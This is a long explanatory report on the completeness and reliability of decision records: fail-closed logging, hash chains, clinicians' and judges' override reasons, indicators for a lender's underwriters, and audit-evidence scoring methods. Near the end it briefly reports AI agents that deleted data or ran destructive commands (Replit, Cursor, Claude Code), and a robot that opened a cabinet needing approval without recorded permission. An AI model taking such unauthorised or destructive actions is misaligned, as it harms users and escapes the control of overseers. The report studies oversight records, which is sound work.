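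The engineers then moved the records to a log that the proxy writes for every request, including rejected and interrupted ones. A crash can still erase a few seconds of records. Sasidharan and colleagues don't say how many records the old queue lost, although they ran both versions side by side to compare them.

Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking requests against an organisation's rules, has a similar weakness. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the program holds its decision log in memory between uploads and drops the oldest entries when the space fills up.

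A better queue can't entirely remove the risk of losing records, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains. If software sends out a decision before the record is safely on disk, the record briefly exists only in memory, and a crash then would erase it. Waiting for the disk avoids this but makes every answer slower.

Beshane measured how much waiting for the disk slows a prototype that records whether a request passed a policy check. The prototype handled about 27,000 requests per second without waiting and about 242 when it waited each time. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Adding parallel workers didn't help, because the prototype writes its records one at a time to keep them in order.

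That is a serious obstacle for PayPal, where a single application has sent 60,000 requests in a minute, but it hardly matters to the lender. At 242 records per second, recording its 10,000 monthly decisions would take 41 seconds in total, and an underwriter who spends minutes on a case wouldn't notice a 16-millisecond delay. Speed is therefore a poor reason to answer first and record later when a person makes the decision. The more important drawback of recording first is that people can't work while the recording system is down.

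### A system that refuses to decide without a record

Shaw's November 2026 study measured how well a fail-closed design keeps its records when something breaks. The system, Oathpost, decides whether AI agents may take actions such as sending an email or querying a database. It checks each action against the organisation's rules and writes its decision to a database before answering the agent. If it can't write the record, it returns an error instead of a decision.

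The organisation chooses in advance whether an error stops the agent's action (the strict setting) or lets it go ahead (the lenient setting). Under the lenient setting, the agent's software saves a "gap marker", a note that the action ran without a decision.

Shaw sent the system 30 requests per second for 75 seconds at a time and in most runs caused a fault from second 20 to second 40. There were thirteen kinds of fault:

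- The database shut down, crashed or froze.
- The network to the database failed, and the held-up data either arrived later or was lost.
- The database responded slowly, with a delay of 50 or 250 milliseconds in each direction.
- The storage for the records filled up.
- The decision system itself crashed (three times per run).
- The program that checks the rules crashed or froze.
- The store for temporary data, such as request counts, crashed or froze.

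Shaw repeated each fault five times and added five runs without faults, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The program that sent the requests kept its own list of the answers, and he compared this list with the database after every run.

The senders received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals, and got no answer to 1,668 requests. The database held exactly one matching record for each decision. Every record matched a request, and no request had more than one.

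A perfect result might also mean that the comparison could not detect a loss. Shaw therefore changed a setting so that the database confirmed each record before it was safely on disk, and then crashed it in five more runs. Seven decisions that the senders had already received were missing afterwards, at least one in each run.

The faults did cause the opposite error, leaving records in the database for 287 requests that never got an answer and for one that the system had refused. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's own client software would already have timed out. An Oathpost record therefore proves that the system made a decision, but not that the agent acted on it.

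In a separate test, Shaw ran 17,810 calls through that client software while he crashed the database, the decision system or the temporary store. Under the strict setting, no action ran without a recorded permission. Under the lenient setting, every action left a decision record or a gap marker. Sixty-five left both because the decision came after the client had stopped waiting, so adding up the two kinds of record would count those actions twice.

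### What the guarantee costs

The system answered every request when there was no fault. During most faults it refused nearly every request, and it usually recovered within about a second of the repair. It refused 19% of requests across all runs, mostly because Shaw deliberately broke something for 20 of every 75 seconds. A company whose database fails for an hour a year would see far fewer refusals.

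A slow database was almost as harmful as a broken one. When messages to and from the database each took an extra 50 milliseconds, only about 12% of the requests sent during the fault received a decision. Writing one record takes several exchanges with the database, and each customer's next record has to wait until the previous one is finished, so small delays add up.

Recording also took time when nothing was wrong. At 20 requests per second, half of the answers arrived within 28 milliseconds, and writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. One customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, but repetitions ranged from 19 to 64 decisions per second. Each record delayed the next by 13 milliseconds, of which only about 2.5 were spent waiting for the disk. Four customers, each with its own decision server, together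 got about three times as many decisions as one customer.

Shaw built both the system and the test, and ran everything on a single laptop. He crashed programs but didn't cut the power, and he tried most faults only five times, so he could have missed a rare loss. He also didn't test the common alternative, which answers first and records in the background, under the same faults. The product defaults to the lenient setting, so a customer who wants the strict guarantee has to switch it on.

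His results concern software that decides about other software, so they don't cover whether a person's reasons get recorded. But the lender faces the same choice between failing open and failing closed. If its record database fails for 20 minutes, an underwriter who has 3.5 minutes per case loses the time for about six cases under a fail-closed design. Under a fail-open design, she decides those cases but leaves no trail. Gap markers would let her continue and show a later reviewer which records are missing. Failing closed seems better for loans that can wait 20 minutes, provided underwriters don't decide on paper and enter everything afterwards.

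### Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

In the runs where Shaw's database lost seven decisions, every log passed its integrity checks. The checks worked correctly, but they only test whether the remaining records are consistent with each other.

Oathpost links its records in a hash chain, like the one in Solozobov's design. Suppose the lender has a chain of 500 records. If somebody deletes record 200, the hash of record 201 no longer matches and the check fails. If a crash erases records 499 and 500, the check passes because every remaining link is correct, and the next decision becomes the new record 499. The check also can't detect a missing record if the software never wrote one for a decision.

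Signed checkpoints help detect lost or deleted records. At intervals the system signs a summary of the chain so far, and anyone with a copy of that summary can show that a later version is missing entries. The newest records remain unprotected until the next checkpoint, as many as several hundred at a time in Shaw's data. Beshane's prototype gives the caller a signed receipt for each decision, which the caller can use later to demand the matching record. Neither method reveals a decision that never reached the recording software. Shaw cites a draft internet standard, according to which "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

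To find missing decisions, the lender has to compare the log with a list from outside it. The lender already has such a list in its records of loans paid out and rejection letters sent. If 10,000 applicants got an answer in a month and the log contains 9,940 decisions, 60 are missing, even if the chain is sound.

A complete, unaltered log can still lack the information a reviewer needs. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) gives the example of whether a person could have intervened. A list of actions, times and permissions isn't enough to determine this, because the answer depends on whether somebody had the authority and enough time to step in at that moment. He argues that a record can establish such a fact only if it labels events in the terms of the question and shows how they relate to each other. The argument rests on logic, and Janssen has not yet reported results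 from his planned experiment, in which three groups of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of records. At the lender, a perfect log could prove that the underwriter declined the loan at 10:51 and that nobody has changed the entry since, but it would not show whether she could open the employment contract herself or had only the model's summary.

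## Warning signs in the records

One empty reason field could be an oversight, so somebody has to count across many files to find out whether a whole department has stopped writing reasons. Much of this counting has happened in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors that an order may be unsafe, for example because two drugs interact. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning and give a reason.

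### Four million overrides in two hospitals

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.45 million medication warnings at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 4.23 million of them, or 95.2%. After each override, the software prompted the doctor to choose a reason from a menu and provided a box for free text.

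In 37.7% of the overrides, the menu entry was "no overridden reason selected". In another 43.3% it was "physician approved override", which adds nothing to the log. Doctors typed something into the box in only 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". About one override in a thousand has a readable typed explanation.

Most of the decisions still seem to have been right. Two pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' health records and judged 79% of them appropriate. They checked similar numbers of most types of warning, but 80% of all warnings concerned duplicate drugs, so weighting their results by how often each type occurred would give about 87%. The exception was warnings about new drug allergies, where they judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. A reviewer who had only the reason field couldn't have told those 16 from the other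 21.

Doctors may also have had a good excuse for typing "CCCC". A patient who needs nine milligrams of warfarin has to take tablets of different strengths, and the software could issue several duplicate warnings for that one dose. On the wards it produced 323 warnings per 100 drugs ordered. People asked that many pointless questions stop answering properly, even when they have plenty of time.

In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found about 8 interaction warnings per 100 orders at a hospital in Medina in 2020. Doctors overrode 92% of them, nearly as high a share as in Riyadh, but gave no reason in only 13% of the overrides. Two hospitals with almost the same override rate can therefore have very different records. This fits the idea that doctors give better answers when they see fewer warnings,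 but the comparison can't prove it because the hospitals also used different menus and counted different types of warning.

### Reasons that turned out to be untrue

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied drug-interaction warnings at 36 American primary-care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* The practices' software already left out many unimportant warnings, but doctors still overrode 60% of those shown. The researchers examined 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the sample represents frequent overriders rather than the average doctor.

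The prescribers chose "other" as their reason for 19.7% of these overrides. The software asked them for details, but they gave any in only 3.6% of all overrides. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, mainly based on the drug combination. They also searched the patients' notes for the 80 cases of "other" without an explanation and found a potential reason in 70, often that the patient had taken both drugs before. The record was therefore more informative than the reason field suggested, although a reason a reviewer finds afterwards isn't necessarily the one the prescriber had in mind.

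The completed fields were less reliable than they looked. The most common override reason, at 44%, was "will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues checked 121 appropriate overrides with this reason and found that the prescriber had ordered the monitoring on time for only 43. An automatic check for empty fields would have passed all 121. If the lender's underwriters often write "will request payslip", someone should count how many payslips arrive.

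Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of this kind, including the one by Slight and colleagues. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. With ranges that wide, you can tell almost nothing about the quality of the decisions from an override rate alone. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overriding in the review, which is worrying if other doctors kept that promise as rarely as the American ones.

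Users gave more informative answers to a newer warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that the warning appeared 1,243 times and that users overrode it in 59.6% of cases. Many of the 98 comments they typed gave a usable reason, such as the patient being unable to tolerate the drug or another doctor being responsible for the treatment. The most common menu choices were again promises, such as to repeat the measurement or review the chart.

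Nearly all of these figures come from warnings that follow fixed rules. A current AI system may give one recommendation about a whole case instead of several trivial warnings about a single dose, so 37.7% does not predict the lender's figure. But people who see no use for a reason field probably fill it in the same way with either kind of system.

### Judges who depart from a risk score

Risk scores in criminal courts are closer to the lender's model. A tool uses recorded facts to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, and a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider such a score. By default, judges had to release people with low or moderate risk without a money bond, and a judge who departed from that default because of danger or flight risk had to explain why in writing.

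According to law professor Smith (2026), in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, judges would write or say only "flight risk" or "danger". He relies on a 2015 news report and gives no count of how often this happened. Judges did often overrule the default. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median Kentucky judge did so for about two thirds of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges released more than 70% of this group without a money bond, while others released almost nobody that way.

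A file that gives only "flight risk" records the legal ground for keeping somebody in jail, but not why the judge thought this defendant would flee. The file would look the same whether the judge knew about a plane ticket or just distrusted the score. Smith suggests limiting the reviewing court to the written reasons and releasing the defendant if they are insufficient. That would give judges an incentive to write more.

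When the recorded reasons aren't useful, researchers have to infer the actual reasons from patterns in the decisions. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendations often gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the tool did.

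Patterns across records can also reveal influences on decisions that nobody would write in a reason field. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* found that in violent felony cases where the tool recommended release without bail, judges followed the recommendation for 43% of white, 32% of Hispanic and 26% of Black defendants. It linked the gap to judges' tendency to overrate risk factors that correlate with race.

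These inferences describe judges as a group and can't establish why one judge detained a particular person, which that person's lawyer would want to know. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, got closer by observing 330 hearings in a New Jersey courtroom, where they could study the reasons judges gave. Departures were common there too, and were more likely for defendants who were already under monitoring or faced more charges. Few organisations can observe everyone who makes decisions, so they depend on what people write down.

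### The lender's 800 overrides

In one month the lender's underwriters make 10,000 decisions and override the model in 800 of them. The reason field is blank in 240 of these cases, and in 200 it contains "other" with no further text. Another 160 have the same phrase, "income confirmed by documents". The remaining 200 each have a reason specific to the case.

| What counts as unexplained | Overrides | Share of 800 |
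|---|---|---|
| Blank fields only | 240 | 30% |
| Blank fields and "other" without text | 440 | 55% |
| All of these and the shared phrase | 600 | 75% |

The lender could truthfully report any of these three rates, so it should choose one definition before it starts counting. Otherwise a manager under pressure will pick the 30%. Making the field mandatory would reduce that figure to zero, but probably wouldn't add to the 200 usable reasons.

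The count also leaves out the 9,200 acceptances. If the loan system doesn't prompt users for a reason when they accept a recommendation, as the Home Office's IPIC tool didn't, the unexplained override rate could be zero even though 92% of the files contain no reasons.

### Six indicators

The lender can calculate all of these from data its systems should already store. The numbers for fast decisions and late reasons are invented, like the other figures for the lender's month.

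| Indicator | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained override rate | Overrides without a usable reason ÷ all overrides | 600 ÷ 800 = 75% |
| Share of repeated text | Notes with the same wording as another case's note ÷ all notes with text | 160 ÷ 360 = 44% |
| Concentration of reason codes | Sum of the squared shares of all codes | 0.34 in the Riyadh hospitals |
| Decisions faster than reading | Decisions made in less time than the material takes to read ÷ all decisions | 1,500 ÷ 10,000 = 15% |
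| Reasons entered late | Reasons saved later than a set limit after the decision ÷ all reasons | 84 ÷ 560 = 15% |
| Acceptance rate | Acceptances ÷ all decisions | 9,200 ÷ 10,000 = 92% |

The concentration formula gives 1 if everybody always picks the same code and 0.1 if ten codes are equally common. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equally common codes that would produce it. For Riyadh that number is about three, although the records fell into twelve categories.

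Each of these signs can have a harmless cause, so a bad number is only a reason to open some files.

**Unexplained overrides.** The reason for an override may be elsewhere in the file, as it apparently was for most of the unexplained "other" cases in the study by Slight and colleagues. A reviewer can check this by opening a few dozen files and looking for a reason written no later than the decision. A short note can be enough, such as "typo in income" when a payslip in the file shows the right figure. A better test than length is whether the note would be equally true of any other override, as "flight risk" would be but "typo in income" would not.

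A software fault may also cause a sudden rise in overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital warning that appeared when doctors opened a medication list before the pharmacists had finished their part. Doctors who override such a warning have done nothing wrong. Sorting the overrides by recommendation type and process step usually shows whether one faulty rule is causing them.

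**Repeated text.** A stock phrase looks normal in a single record, so software can find identical notes only by comparing many records. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, found this problem in his own work. He designed a format for decision records and published five examples from different fields, all of which passed his checks. But a template had produced them, and the eight text entries on how to challenge the decision were identical in all five. A dispute over a data label had the same route of appeal as the approval of a piece of software.

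Wording may repeat innocently because similar cases need similar words. At the lender, a reviewer could draw 30 of the 160 files with "income confirmed by documents" and look for the documents. If 28 files contain them, the phrase is shorthand, and the number of usable reasons is closer to 360 than to 200. If only 9 do, the underwriters are pasting it in regardless. This indicator is also easy to defeat by using an AI system to word the same empty reason differently each time.

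**Concentrated codes.** Many overrides with the same reason code can be a warning sign, but a model with one known weakness will also produce them. If the model handles parental leave badly, half of all overrides may correctly carry the code "temporary drop in income", and the applicants' data should then show such a drop. Comparing underwriters who get their cases at random also helps. If one picks "other" in 80% of her overrides and her colleagues do so in 20%, differences between their applicants are unlikely to explain the gap.

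**Fast decisions.** At 250 words a minute, a 750-word file takes three minutes to read, so an acceptance after 40 seconds looks suspicious. But the underwriter may have read the documents the day before, or the first page may have been enough because it showed that the applicant was under age. This can usually be checked in the log of who opened which document, and when. A case that stayed open for twenty minutes wasn't necessarily read, because the underwriter may have left it on the screen while she was at lunch.

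**Late reasons.** Brandes's checks flag any record made more than 24 hours after the decision. The lender would need a much shorter limit, such as 15 minutes, to catch notes written from memory at the end of the day. If late notes cluster on one afternoon, the system may have been down, which its operating log will show. If they cluster in the week before an audit, staff were probably filling in missing reasons for the auditors.

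The lender has to measure the delay from the time the software saved the note, not from a date somebody typed. Brandes looked at 25 real statements that online platforms had published to explain why they had restricted content, as EU law requires. One platform admitted copying the decision date into the content-date field so that it could upload the statement. Another had put "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Eighteen of the 25 had no free text explaining why the rule applied to the item. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the count of 18 is less certain than the examples.

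### When nearly everyone accepts

An acceptance rate close to 100% is the hardest sign to interpret, because a very good model and a very careless reviewer can both produce it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* gives an example of a good model. Clinicians first diagnosed images of the ear on their own and then saw an AI system's recommendation. The recommendation differed from their diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted it in 79.2% of those. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the recommendation, but in only 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

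These clinicians would have done better if they had accepted even more often. The researchers could tell because they knew the correct diagnoses and had recorded each clinician's opinion beforehand. An acceptance rate alone doesn't distinguish between people who already agreed with the system, people it persuaded, and people who never looked.

For software that people supervise, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It treats anyone who never overrides a machine with known errors as not reviewing at all. That rule is fair only over enough cases. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, there is a 55% chance that an underwriter's 60 cases on a given day contain no error (0.99^60). Over a month of 10,000 decisions, about 100 would be wrong. If the underwriters overrode only 20, about 80 errors got through even if every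 override was correct.

The lender will struggle to measure the error rate because borrowers take months or years to default and rejected applicants never get the chance to repay. The lender could instead have a second underwriter decide a sample of cases without seeing the score, then compare the results. It could also plant cases with known errors, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests, and count how many the reviewers catch. An underwriter who accepts 98% of recommendations but catches nearly all the planted errors is reviewing the cases properly.

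Frequent overrides don't prove careful work either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about correction rates and recommends reading them alongside the reasons, the time spent and a review of individual cases. The Kentucky judges overrode constantly, so someone who checked only for rubber-stamping would have rated them highly.

### Following the numbers over time

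A single month's figures are hard to judge because nobody knows what rate of blank fields is normal for this lender. A change from month to month is more informative if it is larger than chance would produce. With 800 overrides a month and about 30% blank, two months can easily differ by four percentage points without any change in behaviour. For one underwriter with 100 overrides a month, the difference can reach 12 or 13 points.

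Larger changes can still be misleading if work has moved between teams. Suppose team A leaves 10% of its reasons blank and team B leaves 50%. In March each team makes 400 overrides, which gives 40 + 200 = 240 blanks, or 30%. In June team A makes 200 and team B makes 600, which gives 20 + 300 = 320 blanks, or 40%. The overall rate has risen although neither team's rate has changed. The lender should calculate each rate by team as well as overall.

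The lender can test whether workload causes the blank reasons by comparing the same underwriter's records on quiet and busy days. If she leaves 15% of reasons blank on days with fewer than 80 cases and 45% on days with more than 110, lack of time is a likely explanation. If the rate is 40% on both, she probably sees no point in the field. Busy days may bring different applications, such as those that follow an advertising campaign, so the comparison should use similar loans.

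The blank rate can also improve while the records get worse. If underwriters respond to pressure by overriding less, the lender might go from 800 overrides with 240 blanks to 300 with 60. The blank rate has fallen from 30% to 20%, but 500 cases that underwriters used to override now go through as acceptances, perhaps with no reason recorded. A chart of blank fields should therefore also show the number of overrides and cases per underwriter.

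Once staff know that a number matters to their manager, some of them will manipulate it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports a survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, 23 of whom had seen employees resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel, so the 23% may not hold elsewhere. But the bulk changes are a good reason for the lender to keep every version of a note and to avoid tying bonuses to these indicators.

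### Monitoring the model instead of the reasons

Software can watch for some kinds of decay. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested a monitor on 1.37 million real Lending Club loans. He wanted to know whether a lender can notice that its model no longer fits its applicants before any loans have had time to default.

He trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and applied it to every year up to 2018. The monitor compared each year's applications and scores with those of 2008, using measures such as the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, one sorts cases into groups and takes the share of each group in the reference period (e) and now (a):

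PSI = sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

The result is 0 if nothing has changed, and Solozobov set the alarm at 0.25. The index for the applicants' data was already 0.51 in 2009, and the combined alarm was at its highest level every year from 2011. Borrowers and lending standards really had changed over that decade, but an alarm that is always on is no use, so a lender would need to update its reference period regularly.

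He then added artificial faults. When he distorted the applicants' incomes and debts, the measures usually rose further. When he changed only the default outcomes, for up to a quarter of the loans, every measure stayed exactly the same. The measures could not have changed, because the monitor uses applications and scores but not outcomes. If a recession made people with the same income twice as likely to default, the measures would stay the same until the applications changed too.

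Solozobov's experiment didn't test human records. He lists rejection rates and the volume of manual reviews among the signals a monitor could use, but public loan data don't include them and he didn't evaluate them. He also didn't look at overrides or reasons. He measured whether the model's data had drifted, not whether people still explain what they do, so the experiment doesn't directly support his larger claim that governance evidence decays.

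If applicants look less and less like those the model learned from, its recommendations will probably get worse and reviewers should override them more often. A lender therefore has good reason to examine some files if the population stability index (PSI) and the rate at which reviewers accept recommendations both rise for several months.

The same formula works for reason codes, although Solozobov didn't use it that way. Suppose the lender's overrides in March carry the codes "irregular income" (30%), "extra documents" (30%), "data error" (20%) and "other" (20%). By September the shares are 15%, 15%, 10% and 60%. The PSI is then 0.72, far above the alarm level, and most of it comes from "other". But if the shares had been the same as September's from the beginning, the index would be zero every month, because it measures only change, so the lender would still need somebody to read the reasons.

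## Measuring how complete a record is

The simplest measure of the lender's files is field completeness, the share of required fields that aren't empty. Suppose every file has ten required fields, and each is filled in 98% of the time. Field completeness is then 98%, which looks nearly perfect.

But a reviewer works on one file at a time and may need all ten fields in it. Case completeness is the share of files with every required field filled. If gaps occur independently, the chance that a file has all ten fields is 0.98^10, or about 82%. About 1,830 of the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions would then have at least one gap.

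The lender has to count complete fields and complete files separately, because gaps often cluster and neither figure can be calculated from the other. Its 10,000 files contain 100,000 required fields, of which 2,000 are empty. Case completeness would be 98% if a broken program left all ten fields empty in the same 200 files, but 80% if every gap were in a different file.

The difference can be much larger in practice. Surgical teams in many countries are supposed to go through a World Health Organization (WHO) safety checklist aloud before and after an operation. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* reports that the form was in 93% of patients' charts but only 22% of checklists had every item ticked, so a hospital that only counted forms would report 93%.

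### Which fields count as required

Both figures depend heavily on the list of required fields. Suppose the lender requires ten fields, and software always fills all of them except the reason. In the month with 800 overrides, the reason was blank in 240.

| Rule for the reason field | Field completeness | Case completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Required for overrides only | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Required for every decision, but nobody gives one for an acceptance | 90.6% | 5.6% |

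The files are the same in both rows, so the lender could raise its case completeness from 5.6% to 97.6% by changing a rule, without adding anything to the files.

Field completeness is above 90% even under the stricter rule, because software writes nine of the ten fields. An average over all fields therefore mostly measures the software. The lender should separately report completeness for the reason field, which is 70% for overrides.

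Neither measure covers a decision that left no file, so the lender still has to compare its files with the loans paid out and the rejection letters sent.

### Two formulas from robotics

If a warehouse robot stops suddenly and a worker walks into it, investigators face much the same task as the lender's reviewer. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes measures of whether the robot's records are good enough for this. One is temporal continuity, the share of a period without recording gaps:

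temporal continuity = 1 − (total length of the gaps ÷ length of the period)

If the lender's log is down for 20 minutes in an eight-hour day, the result is 1 − 20/480, or 95.8%.

This works well for Temel's robot, which makes ten decisions a second, so any gap in the log means missing records. Underwriters decide at irregular intervals, so a 15-minute gap could be due to a fault or just a staff meeting. The formula also counts minutes instead of decisions. If an underwriter approves a batch of forty applications during those 20 minutes, the log is missing much more than 4.2% of the decisions. Finally, an entry containing only a timestamp closes a gap as well as a full record does.

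Decision reconstructability is about the content of each record. It is the product of three values, each of them 1 if the item is in the log and 0 if it isn't:

decision reconstructability = action × alternatives × rationale

One missing item makes the product zero, so this is case completeness with three required fields. The formula only checks that the items are present, although Temel describes it as measuring whether an independent engineer could tell what the robot did, what else it considered and why it chose as it did. At the lender, an approval against the model's advice with the reason "07: other" would get the maximum score, since the log has the action, the recommended alternative and something in the reason field. Leaving out the input, the model version or the person's identity wouldn't lower the score.

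Temel's evidence traceability is a stricter measure, the share of factors in a decision that a documented chain connects to a sensor reading. For the lender, this would be the share of stated reasons that link to a document in the file. "Letter confirms full salary" would count only if the note pointed to the letter, and somebody would still have to read the letter to check the claim.

Temel reports 99.0% temporal continuity and 98.1% decision reconstructability across 500 simulated decision cycles. We can learn little about real robots from these results because he chose the failure rates himself. The simulation cut off 2% of the rationales and lost 2.5% of the notes on what would have changed the robot's decision. At those rates, we would expect about 22 incomplete records in 500, and he found 23.

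The figures are also inconsistent. If 23 of 500 records fail, the score is 95.4%, not 98.1%. He also gives 96.6% for a scenario with 100 cycles, although a yes-or-no measure over 100 cycles can only produce whole percentages. The calculation may have included some partial credit. The formulas are still usable, but the lender shouldn't use 98% as a benchmark.

Partial credit can also hide the most important gap in a record. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen robot that has to fetch a mug it can't see. The robot opens a cabinet that requires a supervisor's approval, finds the mug and finishes the task. Its audit trail scores 0.6 out of 1 because it contains no decision on whether the robot was allowed to open the cabinet, which is the first thing an investigator would ask about. The paper recommends penalising such failures instead of letting an average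 hide them, though its own overall score is a weighted average.

### Starting from the question

Which gap in a record matters depends on what someone wants to know. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) builds its method around this. Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that evidence is sufficient because a log, certificate or other container for it exists.

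His method begins with a question that an outsider is entitled to ask about a decision. An assessor then works out which properties of the decision the answer requires and grades the evidence for each one. There are eight properties:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what the system did and was allowed to do
- which rule applied
- what the decision was based on
- which data and resources it involved
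- which versions of the model and other components were in use
- how strong the proof is, from a bare assertion to a cryptographic signature

At the lender, a reviewer needs the underwriter's identity, her authority and the lending rule to determine whether she was allowed to approve this loan. Determining why she disregarded the model requires the basis of her decision. A file with code 07 can let the reviewer answer the first question completely and the second not at all, so it has no single correct completeness score.

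| Grade | Meaning | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The records establish the property | A staff number and an approval limit show who approved the loan and with what authority |
| Partial | Relevant evidence exists, but part is missing | The log has the model's general name without the version |
| Structurally unfillable | The available records can't supply it | No system stores what the screen showed |
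| Opaque | The reasoning happened inside a model that nobody can read | Why the language model misread a contract |
| Conflicting | Records contradict each other | One system says the job was temporary, another says permanent |

Solozobov combines the property ratings into a single number by taking their weighted average. Sufficient counts as 1, partial usually as 0.5, and structurally unfillable as 0. His software combines the actor and the authority into one property, which leaves seven.

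He gives "opaque" a weight of 1, the same as "sufficient". Since logs can't capture a neural network's reasoning, he wants auditors to check the limits it worked within: its inputs, the rules in force and the outputs available to it. That is a reasonable substitute for auditing a model, but the weight gives full credit for reasoning that isn't in the record. He also uses this weight for the systems in which a person approves an agent's proposals. If the lender used his software unchanged, a blank reason field would apparently not lower the lender's score.

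### From 53.6% to 100%

Solozobov tried the method on 140 synthetic scenarios, 20 for each type of system.

| Type of system | On one monitored platform | Across several platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program without an agent | 100% | Not included |
| Agent with a person approving its proposals | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| Single agent | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents working together | 67.5% | 53.6% |

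The model's reasoning was opaque in every scenario and contributed one seventh of the maximum score each time. If it had a weight of 0 instead of 1, scores would range from 39.3% to 85.7%.

He also graded three real incidents from public reports: the Replit deletion, a destructive command that a user of the coding tool Cursor reported, and a February 2026 session in which Anthropic's Claude Code wiped a course platform with two and a half years of student submissions. In each case two properties were sufficient, two partial, two unfillable and one opaque, which gives (2 + 1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 7, or 57.1%. The two unfillable properties were the policy and the agent's permissions, the same two he had earlier found missing for Replit.

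All three have the same score, even though one rests on the company's official response and another on an anonymous forum post, which aren't equally good evidence. The formula checks that evidence exists but doesn't assess its credibility. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) treats completeness as only one of four dimensions, alongside how recent the evidence is, how reliable it is, and how well it represents current cases.

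The ranking in the table follows from the study's design, as Solozobov acknowledges, so it isn't a finding about real systems. He wrote both the program that generated the scenarios and the program that graded them, and the grading rules build in his theory that agents make decisions harder to trace. No scenario or incident received the grade "conflicting", so nobody knows yet how well the method handles contradictory records.

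The maturity model has five levels. At the lowest, staff assemble evidence by hand when somebody complains, which takes days or weeks. In the middle, software records the required properties by design. At the top, the organisation continuously monitors whether its records are still sufficient to answer the questions. A system gets a separate level for each property, and its overall level is the lowest among the properties needed to answer the questions. This rule is better than averaging the levels, because a lender with excellent logs but worthless reasons would still get a low rating on any question about reasons.

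### Checks that find a log and stop there

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) is a set of 64 test cases for automatic checks of this kind. It combines eight types of record, such as logs of blocked tool calls and signed delegations of authority, with eight conditions. The record is intact in one condition, and in the other seven a program has damaged it, for example by removing the policy or the model version, or by making the names of the people involved contradict each other. As a result, 8 cases have sufficient evidence and 56 do not.

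| Check | Cases it passed | Wrongly passed | Share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace of the decision? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Does the record match a valid schema? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Is there an entry in a ledger? | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Are four standard types of document present? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Does the record pass the validator for its type? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Property-level scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |

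A program that passed every record without checking it would be wrong in 87.5% of cases, and checking for a trace was only slightly more accurate. When the policy was missing or the names conflicted, the trace, schema and ledger checks were wrong every time.

The scorer, which grades each property separately, never passed a damaged case, but it was unlikely to, because it answers "insufficient" unless its rules establish the opposite. Two much simpler checks passed the same number of cases and made no mistakes either. The scorer is supposed to have the advantage of showing which property is missing, but its judgements of individual properties were right only 56.25% of the time on average (288 out of 512). If each judgement is simply sufficient or insufficient, as the definition suggests, random guessing would get about half of them right. On what the system did and was allowed to do, the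 scorer was right in only 16 of 64 cases. It would often mislead a reviewer trying to find what is missing from a file.

The correct answers in Solozobov's benchmark come from construction rules, so the program that removes the policy also labels it as missing. No person judged whether the remaining evidence could answer the question. Two passes of labelling agreed perfectly, but both applied the same rules, so their agreement shows only that the rules can be applied consistently. Solozobov also made the schema and the scorer, so he could have designed the test to favour his own method, but the result of 56.25% makes this a smaller concern than the labelling.

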